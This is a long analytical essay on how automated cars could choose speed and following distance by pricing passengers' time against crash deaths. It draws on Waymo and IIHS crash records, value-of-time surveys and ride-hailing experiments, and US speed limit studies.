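If we use official US values of $21.80 an hour for time and $13.7 million for a statistical life, and assume *k* = 4 and 7.5 deaths per billion kilometres at 100 km/h, the best speed is about 88 km/h (55 mph). The assumed death rate equals 1.2 per 100 million miles, which is within the range of 1.1 to 1.4 that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for American human drivers since 2014.

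| Speed (km/h) | Time (cents per km) | Deaths (cents per km) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 31.1 | 2.5 | 33.6 |
| 80 | 27.3 | 4.2 | 31.5 |
| 88 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 30.9 |
| 100 | 21.8 | 10.3 | 32.1 |
| 120 | 18.2 | 21.3 | 39.5 |
| 140 | 15.6 | 39.5 | 55.0 |

The total hardly changes between 80 and 100 km/h, so by this measure a designer who misses the best speed by 10 km/h loses little. But deaths per kilometre more than double over the same range. The totals are close only because the time saved offsets most of the extra deaths, so someone who doubts that time can be traded against deaths in this way would not consider the two speeds similar.

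The best speed also isn't very sensitive to the price, because the bracket in the formula has an exponent of one fifth. Doubling the VSL lowers the best speed only from 88 to 77 km/h, although it cuts deaths per kilometre by 43%. Using the $14.2 million figure for 2025 dollars lowers the speed by less than 1 km/h. The weakest input is probably the death rate, which is an average over all American roads and is assumed to apply at 100 km/h. If the rate on a good motorway at 100 km/h were half as high, the best speed there would be about 101 km/h.

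### What the sum leaves out

Counting injuries and damage lowers the best speed. If they cost as much as the deaths and rose as steeply with speed, counting them would have the same effect as doubling the VSL, and the best speed would be 77 km/h. Injury accidents probably rise less steeply with speed than deaths do, so the effect of a given injury cost is somewhat smaller. Counting fuel also lowers the best speed on a fast road, because air resistance grows with the square of speed.

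A slow car on a busy single-lane road holds up everyone behind it, and adding their time to the passenger's raises the best speed. But a crash also blocks the road, sometimes for hours, and counting those delays lowers the best speed. The best speed also depends on how fast the surrounding traffic is moving. Elvik (2014), in *Speed and road safety*, found that accidents are more common where speeds vary more, but that researchers could not yet put the effect into a formula. A car at 88 km/h among cars at 115 km/h may therefore be in more danger than the power model implies.

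The best speed also depends on how many passengers are on board and what they can do on the way. Two passengers have twice as much time to save, which raises the best speed by about 15% if the death rate stays the same. A passenger who can work or sleep during the trip may value the hour less, which would lower the best speed. When the car is empty, a faster trip saves only whatever the operator would lose by having the car out for longer.

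The sum counts every death, inside or outside the car. If half the deaths were outside, the best speed for a driver who cared only about people inside the car would be 101 km/h instead of 88. This is one reason Elvik's 2009 report concludes that roads need speed limits and that drivers free to choose their own speed are unlikely to reach the best outcome.

### Safer software, faster driving

Suppose that automated driving cuts the death rate by 90% at every speed. If the car stayed at 88 km/h, deaths per kilometre would fall by 90%. But the best speed depends on *f*₀, so it rises by a factor of 10^(1/5), or 58%, to about 140 km/h. Deaths per kilometre at that speed are 0.1 × 1.58⁴ = 0.63 times what they were, a fall of only 37%, because most of the safety improvement is used to save time.

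The result is even starker per hour. Since the death cost at the best speed is the time cost divided by *k*, a line of algebra gives

deaths per hour = VTT ÷ (*k* × VSL).

The baseline death rate cancels out. With these values, a car at its best speed kills one person per 2.5 million hours of driving, which is four times the hours per life, regardless of how good its software is. Better software only lets the car travel farther in each hour.

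The table shows how much of this depends on *k* = 4 by repeating the calculation for other exponents and for the exponential curve, with deaths rising at 8% per km/h.

| Relation of deaths to speed | Best speed at human risk | Best speed after a 90% cut in risk | Fall in deaths per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 3 | 92 km/h | 163 km/h | 44% |
| *k* = 4 | 88 km/h | 140 km/h | 37% |
| *k* = 5.5 | 86 km/h | 123 km/h | 30% |
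| Exponential | 87 km/h | 110 km/h | 37% |

The new speed varies a great deal, and I would not rely on the figure of 163 km/h, because speeds far above 120 km/h lie outside the range of the data. The fall in deaths varies much less, because a steeper relation between speed and deaths keeps the new speed lower but also makes each extra km/h more deadly, and these two effects largely cancel.

Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, so the equipment protected people inside cars at the expense of pedestrians. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, or the Peltzman effect, and still dispute its size. A person may not notice that a new braking system has made the car safer, or may notice but not bother to speed up. But a planner that minimises a priced objective drives faster when its estimate of crash risk falls,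 unless a speed limit or a risk limit prevents it.

This is not obviously a mistake. Over a billion kilometres, driving at 140 instead of 88 km/h would save about 4.2 million hours and cause 2.4 more deaths, or 1.75 million hours saved per additional death. At these prices, only about 630,000 hours would be needed to justify each one. Anyone who accepts the prices and the power model at 140 km/h should therefore accept the higher speed. But some of the extra deaths would be among people outside the car. People who were told that automated cars would be ten times safer might also feel cheated by a 37% improvement.

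### What robotaxi records say about baseline risk

The 90% in this example is close to what driverless taxis have achieved for some kinds of crash. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, and counting crashes regardless of fault, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, about 3 instead of the 58 expected at the human rate. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82% fewer that set off an airbag.

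*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit research body, reports a smaller but still large difference. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The analysis covered about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and only 64 police-reportable crashes. Results by city ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, with San Francisco 35% lower.

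None of these figures is a death rate. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes. Its existing comparison also leaves out freeways, where its mileage is still limited. The best evidence on automated driving therefore comes from city streets and does not include a value of *f*₀ at 100 km/h.

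These records also don't isolate *f*₀, the risk at a given speed, because Waymo's cars and human drivers do not drive at the same speeds. Waymo says it designed its software to avoid speeding, among other common causes of fatal crashes. With *k* = 4, driving 10% slower would cut deaths by 34% with no improvement in skill. Some of the recorded gain may therefore come from lower speeds. A planner calibrated as if all of it came from skill would drive faster and lose that part of the gain.

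If the full 82% cut did apply to deaths at a fixed speed, the best speed would rise by 41% and deaths per kilometre would fall by 29%. With a 95% cut, the best speed would rise by 82% and deaths per kilometre would fall by 45%.

People can also offset a safety gain by travelling more. Waymo argues that its service would cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total driving by over 80%, which it considers unrealistic. Waymo seems to understate its case, because at an 82% lower crash rate, people would have to travel more than five times as far by robotaxi as they had by the car it replaced before injury crashes increased.

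### Does the human exponent carry over?

Nobody seems to have measured *k* for driverless cars. Doing so would require many crashes at a range of speeds, and driverless cars don't have many crashes. The records do show that their mix of crashes is different from that of human drivers. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 97% fewer involving its vehicle alone, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of injury crashes in the human benchmark and about half of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a crash type shrinks as a share of the total whenever its rate falls by a larger percentage than the total rate does.

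The automated car is probably the one in front in most of those rear-end crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, in the IIHS study, driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. Slowing down does little to prevent a car from being hit from behind and might make it more likely. If most of the remaining crashes are of this kind, the total number of crashes would depend less on the car's own speed, and *k* would be lower than for human drivers. But these crashes are usually mild, so *k* for deaths might not change in the same way as *k* for crashes in general.

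Elvik and colleagues' argument about braking systems suggests a higher *k*. A car that reacts quickly and brakes hard narrowly avoids more crashes, and a little extra speed would turn these into collisions. The effect on *k* may be small for pedestrians, though. In the rough calculation with people stepping out at random distances, cutting the reaction time from 1.5 seconds to 0.5 reduces deaths by about half at 50 km/h but raises the exponent only from 4.9 to 5.1.

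So the human value is a reasonable starting point, and an error in it would affect the best speed more than the number of deaths. Errors are a bigger concern when a planner extrapolates. A fleet that has only driven at 50 km/h has no crash data at 80 km/h, so the formula would give a higher speed based on a curve fitted to other drivers.

### Choosing the gap to the car in front

Following distance involves the same trade. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing the safety-efficiency balancing of automated vehicle car-following*, set out a way to choose it from explicit values. They weigh the chance of a crash at each following distance, its severity and its cost in money against the value of the traveller's time and the gap's effect on arrival time. A larger gap means accepting a tiny but certain loss of time to reduce the very small chance of a terrible crash. They tested the method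 on recorded vehicle movements at two sites, and the gap changed sensibly as they varied the inputs.

Staying one second further behind the car in front makes a journey of any length one second longer, which costs 0.6 cents at $21.80 an hour. If an average rear-end crash cost an illustrative $60,000, the extra second would be worth taking whenever it cut the chance of a crash on that trip by more than 1 in 10 million. American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, or roughly 1 per 48,000 trips of ten miles. The longer gap is therefore worth keeping if it removes at least about half a per cent of an ordinary trip's crash risk.

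Counting other people's time can change the answer. If 200 cars are queuing for the same bottleneck behind the automated one, its extra second delays each of them by a second too. The cost rises from 0.6 cents to about $1.20, and the longer gap now has to prevent a crash on 1 trip in 50,000 to be worthwhile. That is nearly the whole crash risk of an average ten-mile trip, so counting everyone's time makes the car follow more closely. Liu and colleagues allow for either scope, which they call selfish and systemwide.

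Liu and colleagues also relate the method to the Hand Rule, a test of negligence in American courts. Under this rule, a party must take a precaution if the burden of doing so is less than the probability of harm to a third party multiplied by the size of the loss. They suggest that a manufacturer could use the same calculation to show that it had met its duty of care. A court would then have a specific calculation to examine, including its prices, but a manufacturer that had set the cost of a crash too low could pass its own test and still be negligent.

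Shorter gaps can completely offset an improvement in crash avoidance. Suppose that each additional half second of gap cuts the chance of a crash by the same percentage. The chance of a crash at the lowest-cost gap then depends only on that percentage, the price of time and the price of a crash. Software that was ten times better at avoiding collisions would therefore shorten the gap until the chance of a crash returned to its previous level, or until the gap was as short as the law or the passengers would accept. On these assumptions, the 91% reduction in running into other vehicles would disappear if the cars chose their gaps this way.

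### A crosswalk the car cannot see

The speed formula uses averages over a whole road, but a planner approaching a particular hazard has to estimate how likely it is that someone is there. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) addresses a case like the parked vans, in which a large stationary vehicle hides a pedestrian crosswalk. The Stanford group wanted the car's speed to reflect safety, legality and mobility, and ran the resulting software on an experimental car on a closed course.

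A companion paper, *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018), models a simulated version as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when part of the situation is hidden. The software continually updates its estimate of the chance that someone is crossing, based on what its sensors detect and how much of the scene they can't see. It then picks a speed between zero and 100% of the normal one. It earns 100 points for reaching the end of the 60-metre path, loses 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and loses 5 for going faster than 6 metres per second (about 13 mph) with no view of the crosswalk.

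Thornton compared this probabilistic planner with a simpler one that slowed down in proportion to the hidden area. With a pedestrian standing out of sight behind the parked vehicle, the simple planner slowed, sped up again as its view cleared, and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The probabilistic planner slowed to about 2 metres per second, crept up behind the parked vehicle until it was too close to steer round it, and got stuck. Thornton judged this too conservative. When the pedestrian stood in plain view, the same planner barely got past the parked vehicle before stopping at the crosswalk.

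These weights can make the car timid even though the reward for finishing is twice the penalty for failing to yield, because the penalty appears to apply at every step in which the car keeps moving while someone is crossing. The software starts by assuming a 50% chance that a pedestrian is there, so each step forward then loses 25 points on average, and four steps cancel the whole reward for finishing. At a real crosswalk, the chance that someone is stepping out at a given moment is usually far lower than 50%, so a better estimate would have reduced the car's timidity more than a change in the weights.

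With time priced in dollars, slowing from 10 to 5 metres per second over the last 30 metres costs one passenger 1.8 cents. The car should therefore slow down for practically any crosswalk it can't see into, as with the parked vans. Waiting for a minute costs twenty times as much, so a car that priced its time would have more reason to move on the longer it waited.

The car might still have got stuck. A separate part of the software planned the steering, but only as far ahead as the car would travel in a fixed time. At 2 metres per second, that distance was too short to find a way round the parked vehicle. The speed planner could not account for this, and a higher price on time would have helped only by keeping the car from slowing down so much.

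## What an hour in a car is worth

The best speed of 88 km/h depends on valuing a passenger's hour at $21.80. Halving that value would lower the best speed and deaths as much as doubling the value of a statistical life would. The evidence supports values of time that differ by at least a factor of two, partly because an hour's worth depends on who is travelling, why, and what they can do on the way.

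### Lost time and discomfort

*Autonomous cars and dynamic bottleneck congestion revisited* (Yu, van den Berg and Verhoef, 2019) expresses a morning commuter's VTT as *h* − *v*, where *h* is the value of an hour at home and *v* is the value of an hour in the vehicle. If an hour at home is worth $25 to the commuter and an hour in the vehicle is worth $5, the commuter would pay up to $20 to shorten the drive by an hour. A more pleasant car raises *v* and so lowers VTT, but VTT reaches zero only if an hour in the car is worth as much as an hour at home.

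Dekker, Batley and colleagues (2025), in *Updating the Value of Travel Time*, a review for the UK Department for Transport, show how economists turn this into money. In the simplest model, a traveller's satisfaction with a trip is

*V* = *Ψ* + *λ* × (income − price) + *θ* × (24 − hours of travel).

Here *Ψ* covers the qualities of the route, *λ* is how much an extra dollar matters to the traveller, and *θ* is how much an extra hour matters. VTT is *θ* ÷ *λ*. An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich traveller, which makes *λ* smaller, so a rich traveller can have a higher VTT than a poor one even if both would enjoy the spare hour equally.

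A pair of roads in southern Norway gives an idea of how much discomfort counts. After a four-lane road opened beside an old two-lane one between Arendal and Tvedestrand, the Norwegian transport research institute TØI used traffic counts to see which road drivers chose. Their choices implied that time on the old road was 1.33 times as costly as time on the new one, so an hour on the old road was as bad as 80 minutes on the new. (Some of that difference may be fear of a crash, and a driving objective that already prices crashes would then count it twice.)

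### Asking travellers

Most national values come from surveys in which people choose between a faster, more expensive trip and a slower, cheaper one, such as 35 minutes for €7 or 45 minutes for €5.50. The faster trip saves ten minutes for €1.50, so anyone who chooses it values an hour saved at €9 or more, unless the choice was a mistake or arbitrary. With enough of these choices at different prices, a statistical model can estimate how VTT varies across the population.

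For *Values of Time, Reliability and Comfort in the Netherlands 2022*, Kouwenhoven, Muller and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 9,700 people this way and kept about 7,500 responses after removing suspect ones. They based each person's choices on a trip that person had made, then weighted the results to match the national travel survey. The average for car travel was €10.42 an hour, give or take €0.40. It was €21.20 for business trips, €10.78 for commuting and €9.60 for other trips.

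These values are about 5–20% lower than the previous Dutch survey, from 2009 to 2011, would have predicted after adjusting for inflation and income. *New values of travel time, reliability and comfort in the Netherlands* (KiM Netherlands Institute for Transport Policy Analysis, 2024) takes this to mean that people now want to spend less to save an hour. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think greater comfort is one likely cause, but differences in how the two surveys recruited drivers may also have contributed. Dekker and colleagues warn that people with high values of time are hard to recruit for surveys, especially through internet panels, and about 80% of the Dutch respondents came from such a panel.

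### What Lyft passengers gave up to wait less

*The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) analyses two experiments in which the ride-hailing company Lyft randomly changed the waiting times and prices that customers saw in its app. This let Lyft measure how customers trade money against time without asking them. Together the experiments covered 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million openings of the app in 13 American cities.

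The first experiment ran for eight weeks from December 2015. Lyft assigned customers to a control group or to one of five combinations of price and wait. It lengthened waits by passing over the nearest drivers, which added 1.6 minutes on average. It changed prices by adjusting the surcharge for busy periods, so that completed rides cost about 2.5% more or 2% less than in the control group. In the second experiment, in 2017, Lyft did not change prices and added at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds to the wait.

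Lyft customers requested about 0.4% fewer rides when the wait was 10% longer, and about 5.9% fewer when the price was 10% higher. A 1% longer wait therefore deterred as many customers as a 0.073% higher price. According to the University of Chicago's *For Lyft users, time is money—now, we know how much*, the average wait was 3.08 minutes and the average price was $13.83, so 1.85 seconds of waiting mattered as much as one cent. That is a little under $20 an hour. The published estimate is $19.38 in 2015 dollars, or roughly $26 today.

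The main doubt is about Goldszmidt and colleagues' assumption that saving a minute of waiting for a car is worth as much as saving a minute inside it. They point out that nobody has run the experiment that would test this. Federal guidance, as Caltrans summarises it, doubles the value of time when people are waiting. If that applied to Lyft's customers, saving an hour in the car would be worth under $10 in 2015 dollars. But many of them were probably waiting indoors and doing something else, which is more comfortable than standing at a bus stop. Goldszmidt and colleagues also suggest that their figure may be too low for time stuck in traffic. I would treat $19.38 as good evidence for the value of waiting time, but weaker evidence for the value of riding time.

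Taxi passengers in Prague make a similar choice on an app called Liftago, where nearby drivers bid for each trip and the passenger picks a bid by price, wait, car and driver rating. Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, studied 1.9 million requests and found that passengers valued their time at $13 to $14 an hour on average. This was well above the average Prague wage of about $9.50, though people who take taxis earn more than average. Because the same people used the app repeatedly, Buchholz and colleagues could also compare passengers. The quarter who valued their time most put it at about 3.5 times the value given by the quarter who valued it least.

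A planner that used each passenger's own VTT would therefore drive some people much faster than others. With *k* = 4, a VTT 3.5 times as high raises the best speed by 28% and deaths per kilometre by 172%. The passenger might accept the extra risk to themselves, but a pedestrian would also face almost three times the risk because the passenger was richer or less patient. Using an average VTT avoids this, but gives nearly every passenger a speed they wouldn't have chosen.

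### Longer trips, traffic jams and late arrivals

VTT also varies from trip to trip for the same person. Goldszmidt and colleagues found it was 50% higher at commuting times than off-peak, and 20% higher in city centres than in suburbs. VTT also tends to rise with distance. For personal trips between cities, the federal value is $28.20 an hour instead of $21.80, and the Norwegian report *Tidsverdi som kontinuerlig funksjon av reisedistanse* (2021) fits a curve on which each 1% increase in distance raises VTT by a fixed percentage.

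People value saving time more in heavy traffic than on a clear road. In the last British national survey, from 2014–15, commuters valued saving an hour in heavy congestion at 1.37 times the value for average traffic, and saving an hour on a free-flowing road at only 0.51 times. If the free-flow figure applied to the car at 88 km/h on an open road, its best speed would drop to about 77 km/h. But Dekker and colleagues consider the survey's figures for heavy congestion high by accepted standards, and the British government has not adopted the multipliers, partly because they are hard to build into traffic models.

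People also value knowing when they will arrive. Researchers usually measure uncertainty about this as the standard deviation of journey time, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that car travellers would pay 0.32 times as much to remove an hour of it as to save an hour of travel. A trip that averages 20 minutes with a standard deviation of five is therefore as bad as one that always takes 21.6. If a cautious car occasionally makes a long stop behind a van, the stops could bother passengers by making journey times less predictable as well as longer on average. Driverless taxi passengers quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) already complained that the cars often didn't arrive when the app had estimated, and one said that the app gave no time when no car was available.

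### Whether a few seconds count

Researchers disagree about whether time lost in a short delay, such as the eleven seconds a cautious car loses at a row of parked vans, should be valued at the same rate per minute as time lost in a long one. In the British survey, people's choices implied a lower value per minute for small changes in travel time than for large ones. The official value therefore depends on which size of change the government picks, and it picked ten minutes, as Denmark and Sweden had. The Dutch team tested for the same effect but left it out because the averages were nearly identical whether or not they included it.

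The ride-hailing evidence is also split. Goldszmidt and colleagues found that each minute mattered more when the wait was longer, whereas Buchholz and colleagues found that the chance of choosing a taxi fell almost linearly as its wait grew. Neither study measured a delay of a few seconds, and the smallest change Lyft made was about half a minute.

One argument for counting seconds in full is that even a short delay can make someone miss a deadline. Suppose trains leave every ten minutes and a passenger reaches the station at a random moment. An eleven-second delay usually makes no difference, but it has an 11 in 600 chance of making the passenger miss a train and wait ten minutes more, so the average loss is still eleven seconds. The argument is weaker for people who allow a few spare minutes, since they may do nothing useful with the time they gain.

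The usual argument for valuing small delays in proportion to their length is that they add up over a trip. But even thirty delays of eleven seconds total only five and a half minutes, less than the ten minutes on which the British value is based. If small changes are worth less per minute, the official figure is somewhat too high for this purpose.

Whether time is lost or saved may matter too, because people in these surveys often weigh lost time more heavily than saved time. A passenger used to human drivers would experience a cautious car's slower ride as lost time. The delay would therefore count for more at first, but this effect should fade as people got used to the slower ride. Dekker and colleagues note that simple choices between time and money may exaggerate such effects, and that the effects fit badly with the economic theory behind cost-benefit analysis. Valuing each second as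 a proportional share of an hour seems the best default, mainly because the delays add up.

### When nobody has to drive

An automated car lets the former driver read, work or rest, which raises *v*. If the value of an hour in the car rises from $5 to $11, and an hour at home is still worth $25, VTT falls from $20 to $14, or by 30%.

The best speed is proportional to VTT to the power 1/(*k* + 1), so with *k* = 4, a 30% fall in VTT multiplies the best speed by 0.7^(1/5) = 0.93. The car slows by about 7%, from 88 to 82 km/h, and a 100-kilometre trip takes five minutes longer. Deaths per kilometre fall by 25%, which also benefits people outside the car, even though only the occupants can use the trip to read.

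This effect is much smaller than the effect of safer software. The best speed depends on VTT divided by the baseline death rate, so VTT would have to fall by 90% to cancel a 90% cut in that rate. If VTT falls by 30%, the best speed after such a cut is about 130 km/h instead of 140, and deaths per kilometre are 53% below the human level instead of 37%.

Whether 30% is realistic depends on the trip. Dekker et al. review surveys by Kolarova et al. (2019), Kolarova and Steck (2020), Choi et al. (2023), Kato et al. (2024) and Fu et al. (2019). The last column of the table applies each result to the 88 km/h example.

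| Survey | Trips | VTT in the automated car | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolarova and colleagues, Germany | Commuting | 41% lower | 79 km/h |
| Kolarova and colleagues, Germany | Leisure and shopping | No change | 88 km/h |
| Kolarova and Steck, Germany | Long-distance | 22% lower | 84 km/h |
| Choi and colleagues, South Korea | Commuting | 26% lower than with a manual driving option | 83 km/h |
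| Kato and colleagues, Tokyo | Leisure | 7% lower, not statistically significant | 87 km/h |
| Fu and colleagues, Munich | Driverless taxi instead of own car | 18% higher | 91 km/h |

In a planning scenario with rapid technological change, the UK Department for Transport reduces the value of travel time by 21%, which would lower the best speed by less than 5%.

All these surveys asked about hypothetical vehicles. The German answers behind the 41% date from 2017, when hardly anyone had been in a driverless car, and respondents may have pictured anything from a private office to a shared minibus. The Munich survey also offered flying taxis, and Dekker and colleagues advise caution about its values. The type of vehicle matters, since Choi and colleagues found a value of travel time of $13.67 an hour for a shared automated car and $7.61 for a private one.

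People who already travel without driving provide a check. Wardman and colleagues (2020) estimated from a survey of British rail passengers that phones and laptops had lowered VTT by about 12–16%. The reduction may be smaller in cars, because trains have tables and a fairly smooth ride, and many people feel sick when they read in a moving car. Only some of the surveys mention motion sickness to respondents. Kouwenhoven and de Jong (2018) found that Dutch public transport users who could spend their travel time usefully had a VTT about 20% lower than other passengers, but found no significant difference among car users. Most of those car users were presumably driving, so the result is only suggestive.

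Someone who switches from an ordinary taxi to a driverless one gains even less, because they weren't driving before. Their VTT should change only if they prefer being alone in the car or find the ride smoother. In Japanese guidelines, a car passenger's VTT is about 14% below a driver's. That may be a better guide to a short city trip than the 41% reduction for German commuters, because a quarter of an hour is hardly long enough to sleep or settle down to work. However, the German surveys found a smaller reduction for long trips than for commuting.

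How a car drives could change its passengers' value of travel time (VTT). A car that brakes gently and takes bends slowly makes reading easier, which would lower VTT and justify driving even more gently. Dekker and colleagues report that researchers know very little about how a car's motion affects what passengers can do.

### The drivers behind

A passenger watching a film may not mind going at 82 km/h, but the people in the cars behind still have to drive. Suppose five of them, each with the full VTT of $21.80, are following the automated car on a road with no room to overtake. Slowing from 88 to 82 km/h adds about 30 seconds to each driver's trip over ten kilometres. It also makes their own driving safer, so a planner that counts their time has to count their risk too. If all six cars face the same risk at a given speed, the best speed for the group depends on their average VTT, which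 is only 5% below the full value. That speed is 87 km/h, which removes almost all of the slowdown.

When the automated car slows for the row of parked vans in town, five cars behind it could each lose eleven seconds too. Counting their time raises the cost of slowing from six cents to about 37 cents, so slowing is justified only if it cuts the chance of a death by at least about 1 in 38 million, up from 1 in 225 million. The true cost is often lower, because the drivers behind lose no time if the next traffic light is red, and they are also less likely to hit a child while they are held to 10 mph.

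Automated cars can also delay other people by changing when their passengers travel. *Robot Cars and Dynamic Bottleneck Congestion* (van den Berg and Verhoef, 2015) models commuters who all want to pass a bottleneck at the same time. Some travel early or late to avoid the queue. The queue grows towards the preferred time just fast enough to cancel the benefit of arriving closer to it. If being an hour early costs *β* and an hour of travel costs *α*, each minute closer to the preferred time adds *β* ÷ *α* minutes of queuing. If automation lowers *α* by 30%, the queue grows 43% faster.

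In this model, people in automated cars travel in the middle of the rush hour because they mind queuing least, and others who travel then face longer queues. Automated cars may also increase the number of vehicles that can pass the bottleneck, which would shorten the queues. Predictions of that increase if all cars were automated range from 1% to more than 400%, so we can't tell from the model whether other travellers would end up better or worse off.

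Yu and colleagues extend the model by asking whether the car is more like home or the office. If it is more like the office, arriving late matters less to the passenger than before, because work has already started. The passenger then has less reason to want a late car to hurry, even if everyone queuing behind it wants it to.

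## What travellers' choices reveal

Lyft's passengers traded money for time, with little effect on their safety. To infer a price for risk, researchers need choices in which people accept more danger to arrive sooner. Drivers routinely make such choices, but researchers can't tell from a car's speed alone how much time or danger the driver thinks is at stake. The best-known evidence comes instead from American states that had to choose between two speed limits.

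### States that chose 65 over 55

In 1974 the US Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph, but only on rural interstates, the long-distance motorways outside towns. Forty states did so at once, seven kept 55, and the other three had no rural interstates.

*Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2002) treats a state's decision to raise its speed limit as a trade of lives for time. In the version published in 2004, the higher limit raised speeds by about 4%, or 2.5 mph, and death rates by about 35%. (The speed increase in the 2002 version is 3.5%, or 2 mph.) The 21 states with usable data saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, that time was worth $1.54 million per life in 1997 dollars, or about $3 million today, with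 a sampling error of perhaps a third.

Their companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), explains why the measurement is difficult. Comparing speeds and deaths across roads and years shows almost no relation, probably because drivers slow down when a road is dangerous, for instance in bad weather. A planner trained on ordinary driving records could wrongly treat speed as harmless for the same reason. Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore used only the changes in speed caused by the new limit. They compared rural interstates with roads where the limit had stayed at 55, both within the same states and in states that had declined to change it.

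On this comparison, 10% more deaths went with about 1% less travel time. Before the change, the adopting states had one death per 1.18 million hours of driving on rural interstates. Drivers therefore saved about a tenth of that time, or 118,000 hours, for each extra death, which is close to the headline figure.

The $1.54 million is an upper bound on the adopting states' average value of a statistical life (VSL). A state would accept $1.54 million in time gained per death whether its VSL was $1 million or $1.5 million, so adoption doesn't show how far below the bound the average was. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also tried to estimate the VSL itself from which states adopted and which didn't. Their estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

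The bound may be too low because Ashenfelter and Greenstone counted hours of vehicle travel, and American cars carried about 1.7 people on average. Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, adjusts their figure for passengers and inflation and gets $3.28 million in 2006 dollars, or a little over $5 million today. That is about 212,000 hours of people's time per life.

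The other reason is that deaths rose very steeply. A 35% rise in deaths from a 4% rise in speed implies a *k* of nearly 8 in the power model, compared with Elvik and colleagues' best estimate of 5.5. If *k* were really 5.5, the same rise in speed would have raised deaths by only about 24%. Drivers would then have saved about 180,000 vehicle hours per extra death instead of 125,000, and the bound would be about 45% higher. But the new limit may also have widened the spread of speeds, if some drivers sped up while others stayed at 55, and that could have caused additional crashes.

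### Whose price it is

Legislators raised the limits, so the $1.54 million reflects drivers' preferences only if legislators understood the trade-off and chose as a typical voter would have. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible. A widely circulated 1984 report from the National Research Council had set out the effects of higher limits, and no state that raised its limit in 1987 later reversed the decision.

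The lack of reversals is weak evidence, though. The adopting states had each averaged about 50 deaths a year on rural interstates, so a 35% rise meant roughly 17 more per state each year. Voters saw the new signs but might not have noticed an increase of that size in a whole state's road deaths.

Voters may also have misjudged the time they would save. Driving 100 miles takes 17 minutes less at 65 mph than at 55, but traffic sped up by only about 2.5 mph, which saves about four minutes. Voters who expected to save 17 minutes would have supported the higher limit even with a much higher VSL than the data imply, unless they overestimated the extra deaths by the same proportion.

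The result is better evidence of what governments will accept on behalf of the public than of what individual drivers would pay. Estimates for individual states run from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, but chance alone could produce a spread that wide, so they don't show which governments value life more.

### The driver's best speed and society's

Van Benthem uses the same change in the law, and the repeal of the national limit in 1995, to study who gained from driving faster. The study compares highways in California, Oregon and Washington where the limit rose with similar ones in the same state where it didn't, before and after the changes. The legal distinction between these roads often depended on when a state had built them or on defence planning, so it was close to arbitrary for this purpose. Van Benthem matches the changes to hourly speed measurements, records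 of highway crashes, air pollution readings and Californian birth records.

Raising the speed limit by 10 mph increased actual speeds by 3–4 mph, accidents by 9–15% and fatal accidents by 34–60%. Carbon monoxide near the roads rose by 14–24%. Fetal deaths in the last three months of pregnancy rose by about 9%, though that result depends on how wide an area around the road counts as exposed.

Van Benthem valued an hour at the after-tax wage of $15.37 and a statistical life at $7.4 million, both in 2006 dollars. At these values, the time saved was worth $156 million a year and the costs were $345 million, or 2.2 times as much. Including the effects of pollution on adults' health raises the ratio to 3.5, and lower values of time raise it to as much as seven.

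The VSL at which costs and benefits would be equal depends on whose costs count:

| Costs counted | Faster driving pays if the VSL is below |
|---|---|
| The driver's own crash risk and fuel | $6.02 million |
| Everyone's fatal crashes | $5.08 million |
| Also injuries and damage | $3.70 million |
| Also fuel and climate | $2.78 million |
| Also fetal and infant health | $1.96 million |
| Also adult health | $0.87 million |

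A driver with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $5 million benefits from speeding up but makes society as a whole worse off. Van Benthem concludes that the best speed limit was somewhat below 55 mph, even though going faster would have made sense for many individual drivers.

The risk that drivers impose on others explains only part of this gap. Van Benthem treats a single-vehicle crash as the driver's own risk unless it kills a pedestrian, and divides the cost of other crashes equally among the vehicles involved. About 52% of fatal highway crashes involved one vehicle. If the rest had involved two each, about 24% of the fatal crash cost would have fallen on other people. In the earlier example with *k* = 4, a driver who ignored that 24% would choose 93 km/h instead of 88. Air pollution explains most of the remaining gap.

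Petrol cars' emissions now start to climb steeply at about 65 mph instead of 55, and electric cars have no exhaust. For an automated car that is electric, the $3.70 million row is therefore probably closer than the last one. That figure is about $6 million today, still less than half the US Department of Transportation's value, so the higher limit would still fail the test at 1987 crash rates. Safer modern roads would raise the threshold, perhaps enough for the higher limit to pass. In town the external share is larger than on a freeway, because many of the people at risk are on foot.

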